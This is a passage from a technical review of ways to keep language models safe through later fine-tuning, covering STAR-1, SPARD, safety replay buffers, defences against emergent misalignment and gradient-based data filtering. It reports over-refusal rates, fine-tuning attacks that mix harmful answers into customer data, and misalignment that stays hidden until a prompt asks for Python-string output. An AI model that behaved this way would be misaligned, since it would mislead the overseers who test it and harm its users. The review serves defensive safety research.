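*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It also uses balancing, but only after a strict quality filter. Wang, Tu and colleagues collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates by comparing wording and embeddings, which left 40,961. GPT-4o assigned these to eight harm categories. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each request, guided by a written policy for its category. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the relevant policy, and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three.

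Balancing cut these down to 1,000. Each example gets a value based on two shares: $p_s$, the share of the remaining examples that come from the same source, and $p_c$, the share that fall in the same category. The value is the product $p_s p_c$ when both shares are at least average, and zero when either is below average. The procedure removes the example with the highest value, recalculates, and repeats. (Wang and colleagues call this value a probability, but the highest always goes first.)

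Suppose one category makes up 30% of the examples and one source supplies 20% of them. An example from both has a value of 0.06 and is a likely candidate for removal. An example in the same category from a source that supplies only 2% has a value of zero, because that source is below average. The rule therefore removes examples only when their category and source are both common. Balancing by source also adds variety that harm categories miss, since some sources contain requests written by people and others contain requests generated by models or from templates.

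The final set is more even than the original collection, but some categories still have fewer examples because few received full marks and Wang and colleagues preferred not to add weaker ones. They trained five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on the set. The average share of safe responses on four tests rose by 40 percentage points, while scores on reasoning tasks fell by about one point.

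The training set was clearly effective, but the experiments don't reveal how much balance contributed. Wang and colleagues name diversity as one of their three principles, and their ablations, which change one part of the recipe at a time, test the other two. These are the results for the reasoning model with 7 billion weights:

| Training data | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| None | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, an earlier reasoning dataset, 1,000 random examples | 67.1% |
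| SafeChain, all 40,000 examples | 70.6% |
| STAR-1 pool, 1,000 examples with an average quality score of 7.7 | 83.9% |
| STAR-1 without the chains of thought | 79.2% |
| STAR-1 | 93.3% |

Wang and colleagues don't report an ablation for diversity, which would train on 1,000 random examples from the 2,368 with full marks. Their comparison with lower-scoring examples may also mix the effects of quality and diversity, because they don't mention balancing the lower-scoring set. Still, 1,000 excellent examples beat 40,000 ordinary ones by more than 20 points, while Pham and colleagues gained at most four points of ASR from balancing by category. Selecting for quality therefore looks like a better first step than balancing categories, although the tests and models differ.

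The best format for examples depends on the model. Ordinary models, which answer without a written chain of thought, gained 14.3 points on average from STAR-1 with the reasoning removed and 10.7 points with it included. A buffer of refusals that include reasoning could therefore be a poor choice for a model that doesn't normally write out its reasoning.

### Harmless requests

Keeping only refusals of harmful requests from Pham and colleagues' pool has opposing effects on over-refusal. It removes harmless requests that were wrongly refused, which should reduce over-refusal, but it also removes harmless requests that were properly answered. The Alpaca data still has thousands of properly answered harmless requests, though few are likely to look dangerous.

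Pham and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming. They report that it rose noticeably as they added more safety examples, though they plot the rates without giving exact figures. They conclude that a small, well-chosen set makes a model less overcautious. Their evidence supports keeping the set small more than it supports choosing it carefully, because their graph shows random sampling and the three refusals-only rules but omits the unrestricted versions of those rules.

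*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) gives a reason to worry about buffers that contain only refusals. Refusals are worded similarly and depend on little about the request beyond a coarse signal that it is harmful. This could explain why a model learns to refuse from so few examples, and why it then refuses questions that merely sound harmful. The paper also raises the possibility that later fine-tuning easily overwrites behaviour learned this way. Pham and colleagues tested their models right after a run that included the safety examples, so a refusals-only buffer might do less well after the next update.

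STAR-1 also consists entirely of harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues noticed over-refusal in the models they trained on it. To fix this, they had GPT-4o turn the harmful requests into harmless ones with similar wording, so that a question about breaking into a house became one about breaking into a locked Excel spreadsheet. Including up to 915 of these in the training data, with helpful answers, raised the average XSTest score of two models from 68.9% to 78.1% (a partial refusal counts as half an answer). The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

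*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes its harmless examples from WildJailbreak, choosing requests framed like attacks. The model being trained responds to each request four times. If at least one response isn't a refusal, the method adds the request and one such response to the training data. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, so if refusals were spread evenly over the requests, all four responses would be refusals for about one request in a thousand. But the method discarded 9% of the requests because the model refused all four times. Over-refusal is evidently concentrated in certain requests, and the filter discards the ones the model most needs to learn to answer.

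## Choosing safety examples for relevance and diversity

Balancing by harm category produces the same buffer whether the model is about to learn maths or medicine. A trainer could instead choose safety examples to suit the new data. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) lists several continual learning methods that choose what to replay based on the incoming data. *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to safety. Its method searches for safety examples that resemble the new data but not each other, and it also changes how the model trains on them.

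Chen and colleagues had fine-tuning services in mind, where a customer may slip harmful examples into ordinary data. In all their experiments, they took the data for an ordinary task and added harmful requests with harmful answers, equal to 10% of the task data.

### The determinant as a measure of variety

SPARD scores sets of examples with a determinantal point process (DPP), which gives varied sets a higher probability than repetitive ones. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) traces DPPs to a model of fermions, particles, such as electrons, that never share the same state.

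The calculation starts with a table of similarities. If every embedding has length 1, the similarity of two examples is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and each example has a similarity of 1 with itself. For two examples with similarity $s$, the table and its determinant are

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\ s&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det L=1\cdot 1-s\cdot s=1-s^2$$

Geometrically, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram formed by two embeddings drawn as arrows from the same point. Perpendicular arrows give a determinant of 1. A similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19, and a similarity of 0.99 gives 0.02. Two identical examples give zero because the parallelogram collapses into a line.

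The arrows for three examples form the edges of a slanted box, and the determinant of their three-by-three table of dot products is the square of the box's volume. The same holds for larger sets in more dimensions. If two examples are nearly identical, the volume is close to zero, however varied the others are.

*Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) gives a version for sets of a fixed size, in which the probability of a set is its determinant divided by the sum of the determinants of all sets of that size. This version is the natural choice for a buffer that holds a fixed number of examples.

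### Adding relevance

An ordinary DPP over safety examples ignores the new task. Chen and colleagues therefore give each safety example $x_i$ a relevance score, which is its similarity to the closest example in the fine-tuning data:

$$q_i=\max_{x_z\in D_{\text{ft}}}\ \mathrm{sim}(x_i,x_z)$$

They then multiply every entry of the similarity table by the relevance of the two examples concerned, raised to a power $\beta$:

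$$\hat L_{ij}=(q_i q_j)^{\beta}\,L_{ij}$$

For a set $C$, the determinant splits into two factors:

$$\det \hat L_C=\Big(\prod_{i\in C}q_i^{2\beta}\Big)\cdot\det L_C$$

The product over $q_i$ rewards relevance, and $\det L_C$ rewards diversity. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* had already split the determinant into item quality and diversity. SPARD uses relevance to the new data as the quality term.

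The exponent $\beta$ sets the balance between relevance and diversity. At $\beta=0$, relevance has no effect. As $\beta$ grows, relevance counts for more, until the method chooses relevant examples even when they are very similar to each other.

Suppose that the new data is about accounting and a buffer has room for two of three refusals. Examples 1 and 2 both refuse requests for forged invoices. Each has a relevance of 0.9, and their similarity is 0.9. Example 3 refuses a request for help with stalking. Its relevance is 0.5 and its similarity to example 1 is 0.2. With $\beta=1$, the two pairs that include example 1 score

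$$(0.9\times 0.9)^2\times(1-0.9^2)=0.125\qquad\text{and}\qquad(0.9\times 0.5)^2\times(1-0.2^2)=0.194$$

so the varied pair wins. With $\beta=2$, the order reverses.

| Pair | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (both relevant, nearly alike) | 0.190 | 0.125 | 0.082 |
| 1 and 3 (one less relevant, very different) | 0.960 | 0.194 | 0.039 |

The scores cross when $\beta$ is about 1.4. If example 2 were an exact copy of example 1, the pair would score zero at any $\beta$.

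Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 4, which would make relevance dominate in this example. Their actual relevance scores are close together, though. In one experiment, 69% of the safety examples scored above 0.9. With $\beta=4$, an example with a relevance of 0.95 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one with 0.90, compared with only 1.1 times with $\beta=1$.

Checking every possible set is impractical for a pool of thousands, so SPARD adds one example at a time, always choosing the one that gives the largest determinant. With $\beta=1$, it could start with example 1, which scores 0.81 alone. Adding example 2 would multiply that score by 0.154 and adding example 3 would multiply it by 0.240, so it adds example 3. The selection involves no randomness, so the same pool and new data always produce the same buffer.

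The relevance factor also limits the tendency of diversity-aware selection to pick too many outliers, since a very strange example is unlikely to resemble the new data. However, it does not exclude a relevant request paired with a bad answer.

### Does similarity to the task make examples better?

Chen and colleagues motivate the method with an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, mixed with harmful examples from BeaverTails. They took safety examples from BeaverTails and LatHarmful that varied in their similarity to this mixture. The ASR was 68.8% with the least similar examples and fell to 11.4% as similarity increased, but rose to 16.6% with the most similar ones, whose average similarity was about 0.94.

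They conclude that relevant examples give a stronger corrective signal, but that the most similar ones are redundant and don't cover other kinds of harm. This is plausible, though the curve could have other explanations.

Most importantly, the "task" data includes the attack. A safety example's relevance depends on the single closest example in the mixture, and a harmful request from BeaverTails is probably much closer to another harmful request than to a maths problem. The highest scores may therefore go to safety examples that resemble the harmful ones. Chen and colleagues' plot of the embeddings fits this, since they describe the most relevant examples as clustering tightly around the attack. When the customer's data answers a request harmfully, replaying a refusal of a similar request counteracts that data directly. Harmless fine-tuning data contains no harmful answers to counteract,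 so the curve is weak evidence that refusals resembling maths problems protect a model that is learning maths.

The test has a similar problem because Chen and colleagues test each attack on held-out requests from the same collection as the attack. Safety examples that resemble the attack therefore also resemble the test.

Similarity may also be a proxy for an example's source or format. To make safety data more relevant, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 2 13B rewrite it in the format and style of each new task. With examples from the noisy BeaverTails collection, this lowered the average ASR of Llama 3 from 59.2% to 20.5%, about the same as using no safety data. With the cleaner Aegis collection, it lowered the ASR from 7.5% to 6.1%. Rewriting examples from either collection also helped the other two models they tested. Matching the task's format may well be useful, but the rewriting model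 may also correct some bad answers in noisy examples. For Llama 3, switching from BeaverTails to Aegis lowered the ASR more than rewriting BeaverTails did.

The rise at the end of the curve is only 5.2 points. Some of it could come from chance variation between training runs.

### Correcting the weights after each update

The second part of SPARD changes the training procedure. After each ordinary update on the new data, the program computes the loss $\ell$ on one of the chosen safety examples. If the loss is at or below a threshold $\tau$, nothing more happens. If it is above the threshold, the program moves the weights from their new position $\theta^+$ in the direction that lowers the safety loss:

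$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta^+-\alpha\,g,\qquad \alpha=\min\Big(\frac{\ell-\tau}{\|g\|^2},\ \eta_{\text{safe}}\Big)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the safety loss, and $\eta_{\text{safe}}$ caps the size of the correction. The threshold was 0.2, which corresponds to giving each token of the refusal a probability of about 82%.

Without the cap, this is the smallest move that would bring the loss back to the threshold if the loss changed linearly. Suppose the loss is 0.5 and $\|g\|^2$ is 4. Then $\alpha$ is $0.3/4=0.075$, and the move lowers the loss by about $0.075\times 4=0.3$, back to the threshold of 0.2.

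Chen and colleagues set the cap equal to the learning rate, 0.00005, so the correction in this example would be 1,500 times smaller. Unless the gradients are very large, the "projection" is then an ordinary small training step on a safety example. The program skips this step when the model already refuses confidently enough. Removing the cap lowered the average ASR from 9.45% to 5.03%, but maths accuracy fell from 85.8% to 81.9%.

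Unlike A-GEM, which acts only when an update conflicts with the buffer, SPARD acts whenever the safety loss is too high, so it can also restore refusals that earlier updates weakened.

### Results under attack

The main tests used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on maths data with four kinds of harmful data mixed in. GPT-4o mini rated each response for harm from 1 to 5, and responses rated above 2 counted towards the ASR. Methods that mixed in or selected safety data used an amount equal to 3% of the fine-tuning data. The table gives averages over the four attacks.

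| Method | Qwen: ASR | Qwen: maths | Llama: ASR | Llama: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.02% | 77.71% | 30.60% | 62.32% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.93% | 86.77% | 91.36% | 72.27% |
| Random safety examples mixed in | 73.59% | 86.28% | 82.01% | 72.21% |
| Lisa | 19.12% | 78.45% | 24.19% | 65.03% |
| SafeGrad | 30.18% | 85.71% | 71.77% | 64.29% |
| SPARD | 9.45% | 85.77% | 12.09% | 71.23% |

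(SafeGrad removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety.) SPARD had the lowest ASR on both models and kept nearly all the gains in maths. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, its ASR with Qwen was 14.54%, compared with 40.29% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also had the lowest ASR in smaller tests on film reviews and code, on two other Qwen models, and on a small model trained without LoRA.

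Qwen was safer after fine-tuning with SPARD than before, so the method apparently taught it to refuse some requests that it used to answer. The improvement came entirely from the attacks based on BeaverTails questions. On the unmodified questions, the ASR fell from 25.8% to 10.0%, while on LatHarmful it stayed at 7.88%. The model may also have become overcautious, since the safety pool contains only harmful requests with safe responses, but Chen and colleagues don't report an over-refusal rate.

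### How much comes from selection

Chen and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the safety examples, with and without the correction step. These are the average ASRs for Qwen on maths:

| Safety examples | Mixed into ordinary training | With the correction step |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar to the new data | 82.11% | 58.82% |
| Random | 73.59% | 15.85% |
| Most similar | 74.62% | 16.51% |
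| Relevant and diverse (SPARD) | 74.90% | 9.45% |

In ordinary training, the examples SPARD chose did slightly worse than random ones. With the correction step, they did 6.4 points better. The correction step made a far larger difference, lowering the ASR with random examples by almost 58 points. Some of that reduction may come from repetition. Ordinary mixing trains on each safety example once per pass, or ten times in all, while the correction step checks one safety example after every update. With eight task examples per batch, each safety example would come up about 40 times.

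Relevance alone did not help. The most similar examples did slightly worse than random ones with either kind of training, much as Yang and colleagues found with replayed facts. The least similar examples were clearly harmful to the defence, so relevance may be most useful for ruling out unsuitable examples. (The paper lists the most similar examples with the correction step twice, under two names and with identical figures. They are evidently one experiment.)

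The comparison has no row for diversity alone. The closest evidence is a single test of different values of $\beta$ on one attack. Values from 4 to 10 worked best, while very small values, which select mostly for diversity, and very large values, which select mostly for relevance, gave a higher ASR. This supports combining the two, but the evidence is limited to one attack, in which similarity to the new data partly means similarity to the attack.

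The 6.4-point gain over random examples is more convincing because it appeared in all four attacks, with margins of 4.3 to 10.1 points. But Chen and colleagues report only one result for random selection on each attack, so a lucky or unlucky draw could move these margins. The gain also depends on the correction step, so a trainer who only mixes a buffer into the new data shouldn't expect it.

### Similar data learned beforehand

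Similarity can have the opposite effect when the model trains on the safety examples only before fine-tuning. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 base models on 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples that were most similar to a later fine-tuning task, least similar to it, or chosen at random. They then fine-tuned the models on that task without replay.

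Models usually ended up less safe when their safety examples were the most similar to the later fine-tuning data than when they were the least similar. One of the largest gaps was for Llama 2 13B, which was trained on 5,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned to summarise chats. It answered 80.3% of harmful requests unsafely if the safety examples were the most similar to the chats, and 70.0% if they were the least similar. Most gaps were smaller, and random examples sometimes did worse than both. When Llama 2 7B was trained on 1,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned on Alpaca, it answered 48.3% of harmful requests unsafely with the most similar examples, 56.3% with random ones and 45.3% with the least similar.

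The two results are compatible. New data may be more likely to overwrite what the model learned from safety examples that resemble it, which would make those examples the most useful to replay. No experiment has tested this explanation by using the same examples in both the original safety training and the replay buffer. If it is right, relevance would be a poor way to choose examples for the original safety training of a model that will go through many updates, even if it helps in choosing examples for the buffer.

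### Choosing again at every update

Relevance depends on the new data, so a buffer chosen for maths may work poorly for medical questions, and the trainer has to repeat the selection at every update. This takes little computing time. For Qwen on maths, computing the embeddings took 3.4 minutes and choosing the examples took 0.12 seconds, out of a total run of four and a half hours. Even a company with Cursor's five-hour release cycle could fit the selection into every update.

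Selecting safety examples for each new task requires the trainer to keep the whole pool, because an example that is irrelevant to the current task may be relevant to the next. This defeats the purpose of a small buffer if storage limits or privacy rules restrict what the trainer may keep. The selection also requires the new task's data to be available before training starts. Somebody may need to check each new selection for bad answers and missing harm categories.

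Over a long series of similar updates, the buffers might also contain few examples of some kinds of refusal. If five updates in a row are about accounting, examples about fraud could appear in every buffer and examples about weapons in few. The diversity term makes this less likely but doesn't guarantee that any particular category is included. Chen and colleagues tested only single updates. They also acknowledge that when the new data is far from everything in the safety pool, the relevance scores become nearly equal and SPARD chooses examples by diversity alone.

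A trainer could avoid repeating the selection by ignoring relevance. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) chooses safety data for variety in the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts. The selection isn't closely tied to any one model, so a trainer could reuse the same set as the model changes.

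Some evidence suggests that choosing safety examples again during training is worth the effort. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses new safety examples on every pass through the data, favouring those with a high loss whose gradients conflict with the current task's gradient. One test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept the task examples the same and changed only the method of choosing safety examples. The safety score is how often a judge model preferred the resulting model's responses to those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model, so 50% means no improvement.

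| Safety examples | Chosen | Safety score | Training time (ordinary = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Once | 80.83% | 1.11 |
| Random | Every pass | 81.71% | 1.18 |
| Highest loss | Once | 82.94% | 1.15 |
| Most conflict with the task | Once | 84.48% | 1.24 |
| Most aligned with the task | Every pass | 83.86% | 1.30 |
| High loss and conflict | Every pass | 87.98% | 1.34 |

Drawing new random examples on every pass added 0.9 points. Replacing a single choice based on conflict with repeated choices based on loss and conflict added 3.5 points, though this changed the scoring rule as well as the timing. Examples whose gradients pointed the same way as the task gradient did worse than examples whose gradients conflicted with it, even when the trainer kept updating the choice. This suggests that the most useful examples are those on which the update is about to make the model worse, which similarity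 between embeddings can't identify directly.

In a separate test, the full method lowered the attack success rate from 52.8% to 15.8%. The model refused only slightly more harmless requests than it did after ordinary fine-tuning (5.8% compared with 4.7%).

*Two to Tango* also applies the method to a sequence of text classification tasks, using examples from old tasks instead of safety examples. With the language model T5, the method's average accuracy was 79.6%, only slightly above the 79.0% for a method called CLoRA but well above the 57.8% for plain replay. The plain replay score looks weak, since Hazard and colleagues got 76.9% from reservoir sampling with T5 on four classification tasks.

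## Scoring examples by the model's own behaviour

*Two to Tango* scores safety examples by the loss and gradient they produce in the model, regardless of topic. Another team uses a similar kind of score to find harmless examples that a misaligned model would be unlikely to write, and mixes them into the new data. Others score the new data itself and leave out the examples most likely to weaken refusals, so they need no replay buffer.

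### The gap between an aligned and a misaligned model

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. For example, a model that has learned to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm in response to an everyday lifestyle question.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested ways for a company that sells fine-tuning to prevent this. One was interleaving, which spreads ordinary instructions and answers evenly through the customer's data. To choose them, the team compared an aligned model with several models that it had deliberately misaligned. The team measured how improbable each model found an answer by its average cross-entropy loss per token, $\mathcal{L}$. (Perplexity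 is $e$ raised to this loss, so the two rise and fall together.) The score is the relative gap between the misaligned models' average loss and the aligned model's loss:

$$s=\frac{\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the aligned model has a loss of 0.8 on an answer and the misaligned models average 1.2. Without $\varepsilon$, the score is 0.5. The small constant $\varepsilon$ matters for very short answers, where the aligned loss may be close to zero by chance. An aligned loss of 0.01 and a misaligned average of 0.05 would give a score of 4 without $\varepsilon$, but only 0.36 if $\varepsilon$ were 0.1.

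The aligned model, where fine-tuning starts, already assigns a fairly high probability to the answer in a high-scoring example. The model's loss on that answer would rise sharply only if training made it more like the misaligned models. Hazard and colleagues' surprise rule, by contrast, stores examples on which the current model has a high loss.

Kaczér and colleagues compared three variants, all drawing on the harmless part of a public collection called WildGuardMix:

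- **Interleaving** picks examples at random.
- **Interleaving+** picks those with the largest gap.
- **Interleaving++** does the same after removing refusals, which it detects from words such as "sorry" near the start of the answer.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of bad legal, medical or security advice. The misaligned models used for scoring had not been trained on the dataset being tested. GPT-4o mini then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to open-ended questions for alignment and coherence. Without added data, 18.8% of answers were misaligned and 18.1% were incoherent, averaged over the four datasets. The table gives the same averages for each amount of added data, with misaligned answers listed first.

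| Added data | Random | Largest gap | Largest gap, no refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1% / 12.1% | 11.1% / 13.6% | 9.6% / 11.9% |
| 5% | 2.2% / 18.5% | 2.3% / 17.0% | 1.0% / 13.4% |
| 20% | 1.2% / 29.6% | 0.5% / 16.5% | 0.5% / 12.8% |
| 50% | 0.4% / 26.4% | 0.2% / 16.8% | 0.2% / 13.4% |

As with safety buffers, adding any suitable data produced most of the reduction in misalignment. At 5%, or about 270 examples, random selection removed 16.6 of the 18.8 points, and the best rule removed another 1.2. Selection had a clearer effect on coherence, because large amounts of random data made many answers incoherent.

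With no added data, 30.3% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's answers were misaligned. Adding 5% lowered this to 5.2% with random examples, but only to 11.3% with the examples that had the largest gaps. Removing refusals lowered the rate to 4.5%. The benefit for coherence also disappeared in this larger model. With 50% added data, random selection gave 7.1% incoherent answers and the best rule gave 9.0%. Every figure comes from a single run per dataset, so the small differences may be chance.

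Refusals scored highly because misaligned models often fail to refuse. They probably filled much of the 5% buffer, leaving less room for good answers to ordinary questions, which the test measures. Pham and colleagues instead found that refusals were the most useful examples, but they tested on harmful requests. Kaczér and colleagues didn't try it, but a trainer who wants to protect refusals could compute the gap using a model that has stopped refusing, and keep the refusals that score highly.

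Scoring takes little compute once the misaligned models exist. The team estimates that scoring 10,000 examples for a model with 7 billion weights takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 GPU-hours for a hundred fine-tuning runs that could all use the same scores.

Interleaving also lets the model learn new tasks. In an arithmetic task that swapped the meanings of the plus and times signs, the model reached 30.0% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning and 36.1% with Interleaving++. With a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs, its accuracy stayed at 0%. But interleaving also let the model learn the narrow harmful task. The model gave misaligned answers to about half of the coding questions with or without interleaving.

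Interleaving can also hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, and with that prompt it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. A safety test after replay should therefore include requests that look like the new training data.

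### Content as well as amount

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular artistic tastes, a dataset that looks innocuous but causes emergent misalignment. To compare two kinds of harmless data, they mixed in either ordinary benign instructions or the same amount of self-reports, which are a model's answers to questions about itself. The added examples made up between 1% and 33% of the mixture.

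Self-reports generally reduced misalignment more than the same amount of benign data. They also did better than inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning so that the model learns to behave badly only when given that instruction. The content of the added examples therefore seems to matter as well as their number. Who wrote them may matter too, because training a model on text it wrote itself tends to change it less than training it on text from elsewhere.

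A second experiment supports the point about content. The team fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on self-reports from a misaligned GPT-4.1. The resulting model was slightly more misaligned than one fine-tuned on the artistic tastes. Self-reports from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect.

The comparison of self-reports with benign data covers one model and one main dataset, and self-reports worked less well against insecure code. Tagade and colleagues suggest that self-reports help most when fine-tuning has disrupted the model's account of what it is. GPT-4.1 gave many inconsistent answers to "Who are you?" after training on artistic tastes, but usually still identified itself correctly after training on insecure code. Tagade and colleagues measured misalignment, not refusals of harmful requests, so self-reports remain untested as a safety buffer.

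### Filtering the new data

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, do without safety data and choose which of the new examples to train on. They score example $i$ by the length of its gradient:

$$G_i=\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)\big\|_2$$

The score is large when a small change in the weights would greatly change the loss on that example. It measures the size of the gradient but not its direction.

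They first fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, chosen in three ways, and measured the ASR on 520 harmful requests.

| Dolly examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Closest to the median gradient | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Their method applies this to every batch during training:

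1. Compute the loss on each example and drop those more than one standard deviation from the batch average.
2. Compute $G_i$ for the examples that remain, and find the median.
3. Train on the examples closest to the median, up to 20% of the original batch.

In a batch of 32, the first step leaves about 22 examples and the last step keeps six. Selecting the examples with the smallest gradients instead gave an even lower ASR on all three models tested, but reduced average task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

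The team then fine-tuned each model on Dolly, school maths, medical multiple-choice questions and reading comprehension, in that order. Qwen2.5-7B's ASR averaged 36.7% over the four stages with all the data, 31.1% with random selection and 10.2% with moderate gradients. The ranking was the same for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The method took 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, because computing a separate gradient for each candidate is slow.

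### Why short answers have large gradients

Bach and colleagues examined 10,000 Dolly examples and found that answers averaged 11.5 tokens for examples with large gradients, 54.6 for those with moderate gradients and 201.7 for those with small ones. Many of the large-gradient examples were classification tasks or questions to be answered from a given passage. A chat model tends to answer at length, so it assigns low probability to a one-word target, and training on that target requires a large change. On this account, the damage comes from a mismatch in format and has little to do with the topic.

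Length may also affect the score directly. The loss is an average over tokens, and in a long answer the gradients of different tokens partly cancel out. If the token gradients pointed in unrelated directions, the difference in length alone would make the gradients of the short answers about four times as large as those of the long ones. The measured difference was about twelvefold, so length could explain part of it but probably not all. Comparing the method with a filter that drops short answers would help separate the effect of length from whatever else the score measures.

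The filter can also remove examples that the model needs to learn from. In multiple-choice data every answer is short, so a large gradient probably marks a question the model gets wrong. After the medical training, the filtered models scored 1.6 to 3.2 points lower on medical questions than models trained on random examples. On Llama, the score fell during that stage, from 59.1% to 58.3%. The filter did protect earlier learning on Qwen3-4B, which solved 61.8% of maths problems at the end of the sequence, compared with 37.8% after random selection.

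Limiting the size of each update with gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, doesn't have the same effect. It lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B only from 36.7% to 31.2%. Bach and colleagues argue that large-gradient examples pull the model back towards its state before safety training. The model's outputs did move towards that earlier state, but the examples' gradients aligned only weakly with the direction in weight space that leads back to it.

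In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) instead filtered examples by gradient direction. From Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 training examples, they removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses. For Qwen 3 1.7B, this lowered the ASR from 47.7% to 37.0% under an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to each request. Removing the 20% that a language model judged least safe lowered it only to 47.3%. The gradient filter also made Llama and Olmo models safer. The examples it removed were clearly shorter than the rest in only six of the collection's eleven main parts, so short answers can't fully explain why some harmless data weakens safety.

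*DataShield* (2026) groups existing filters by whether they use loss, gradients or the model's internal representations. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), for example, scores harmless-looking examples by their representations in intermediate layers.

### Disagreement in the buffer and in the new data

If a model has begun to assign a low probability to a refusal stored in the safety buffer, it is losing that behaviour, and training on the refusal helps to restore it. This is why *Two to Tango* favours safety examples with a high loss, and why some methods look for requests the model handles badly and replay them with revised answers. In new data, however, training on low-probability responses can be damaging because it pushes the model away from what it learned before.

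Other evidence suggests that new data does less damage when the model already assigns it high probability. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning mainly because the model trains on its own outputs. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) links lower forgetting to training data with low perplexity under the original model. Dubiński and colleagues found a related pattern when they fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers with an inoculation prompt. When they tested with the same prompt, misalignment was 0.2% after training on the lowest-loss answers and 7.4% after training on the highest-loss ones. Misalignment did not rise with loss in this way when the prompt was left out of training.

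Gradient size alone can't separate these two cases. A small training step on a new example changes the safety loss roughly in proportion to the dot product of that example's gradient and the safety gradient. The angle between the two gradients determines whether the step helps or hurts, and their lengths scale the effect. At the same angle, an average large-gradient example from Dolly would have 4.3 times the effect of a moderate one. A rule based on size alone would therefore have to favour large gradients in one dataset and avoid them in the other. Choosing for gradient diversity, as Aljundi and colleagues do, ignores size but compares the stored examples only with one another, so it can't identify the refusals that training on the new data could weaken.

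If the aligned model assigns a low probability to a stored response before fine-tuning, the response may simply be bad, such as a helpful answer to a harmful request. If the probability was high at first and fell later, the model has probably forgotten something. A trainer could use the original model to filter bad responses out of the buffer, then replay the examples whose loss has risen most. The perplexity gap is a similar measure, but it uses misaligned models to predict in advance where the loss would rise.

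## Safety buffers generated by the model

Every selection rule needs a pool of examples, but developers of open-weight models rarely release the examples they used to train their models to refuse. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) worked with four open-weight models in *GR-SAP* and could get the original safety data for only one, OLMo2.

A trainer can have the model generate its own safety buffer before fine-tuning starts. At that point the model still refuses most harmful requests, so its answers are examples of the behaviour the trainer wants to keep. Researchers call this generative replay.

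Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested model-generated replay examples on ordinary language tasks in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*. They showed a base model two examples of an old task at a time and had it write new ones. The latest fine-tuned model then rewrote the answers, and they grouped the results into 20 clusters and kept those near the centres. After learning five tasks in turn with this method, Llama-2-7b scored 52.2 for word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 50.3 when it replayed a random 10% of the real data and 19.0 with no replay.

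The same experiment also tested ways of selecting the real examples. With 1% of the old data in the buffer, choosing examples near cluster centres beat random choice by 0.35 to 0.78 points on three models. With 10%, the difference almost vanished on two of the three.

### How GR-SAP builds a buffer

Fang and colleagues adapted generative replay to safety. Their method, GR-SAP, has five steps:

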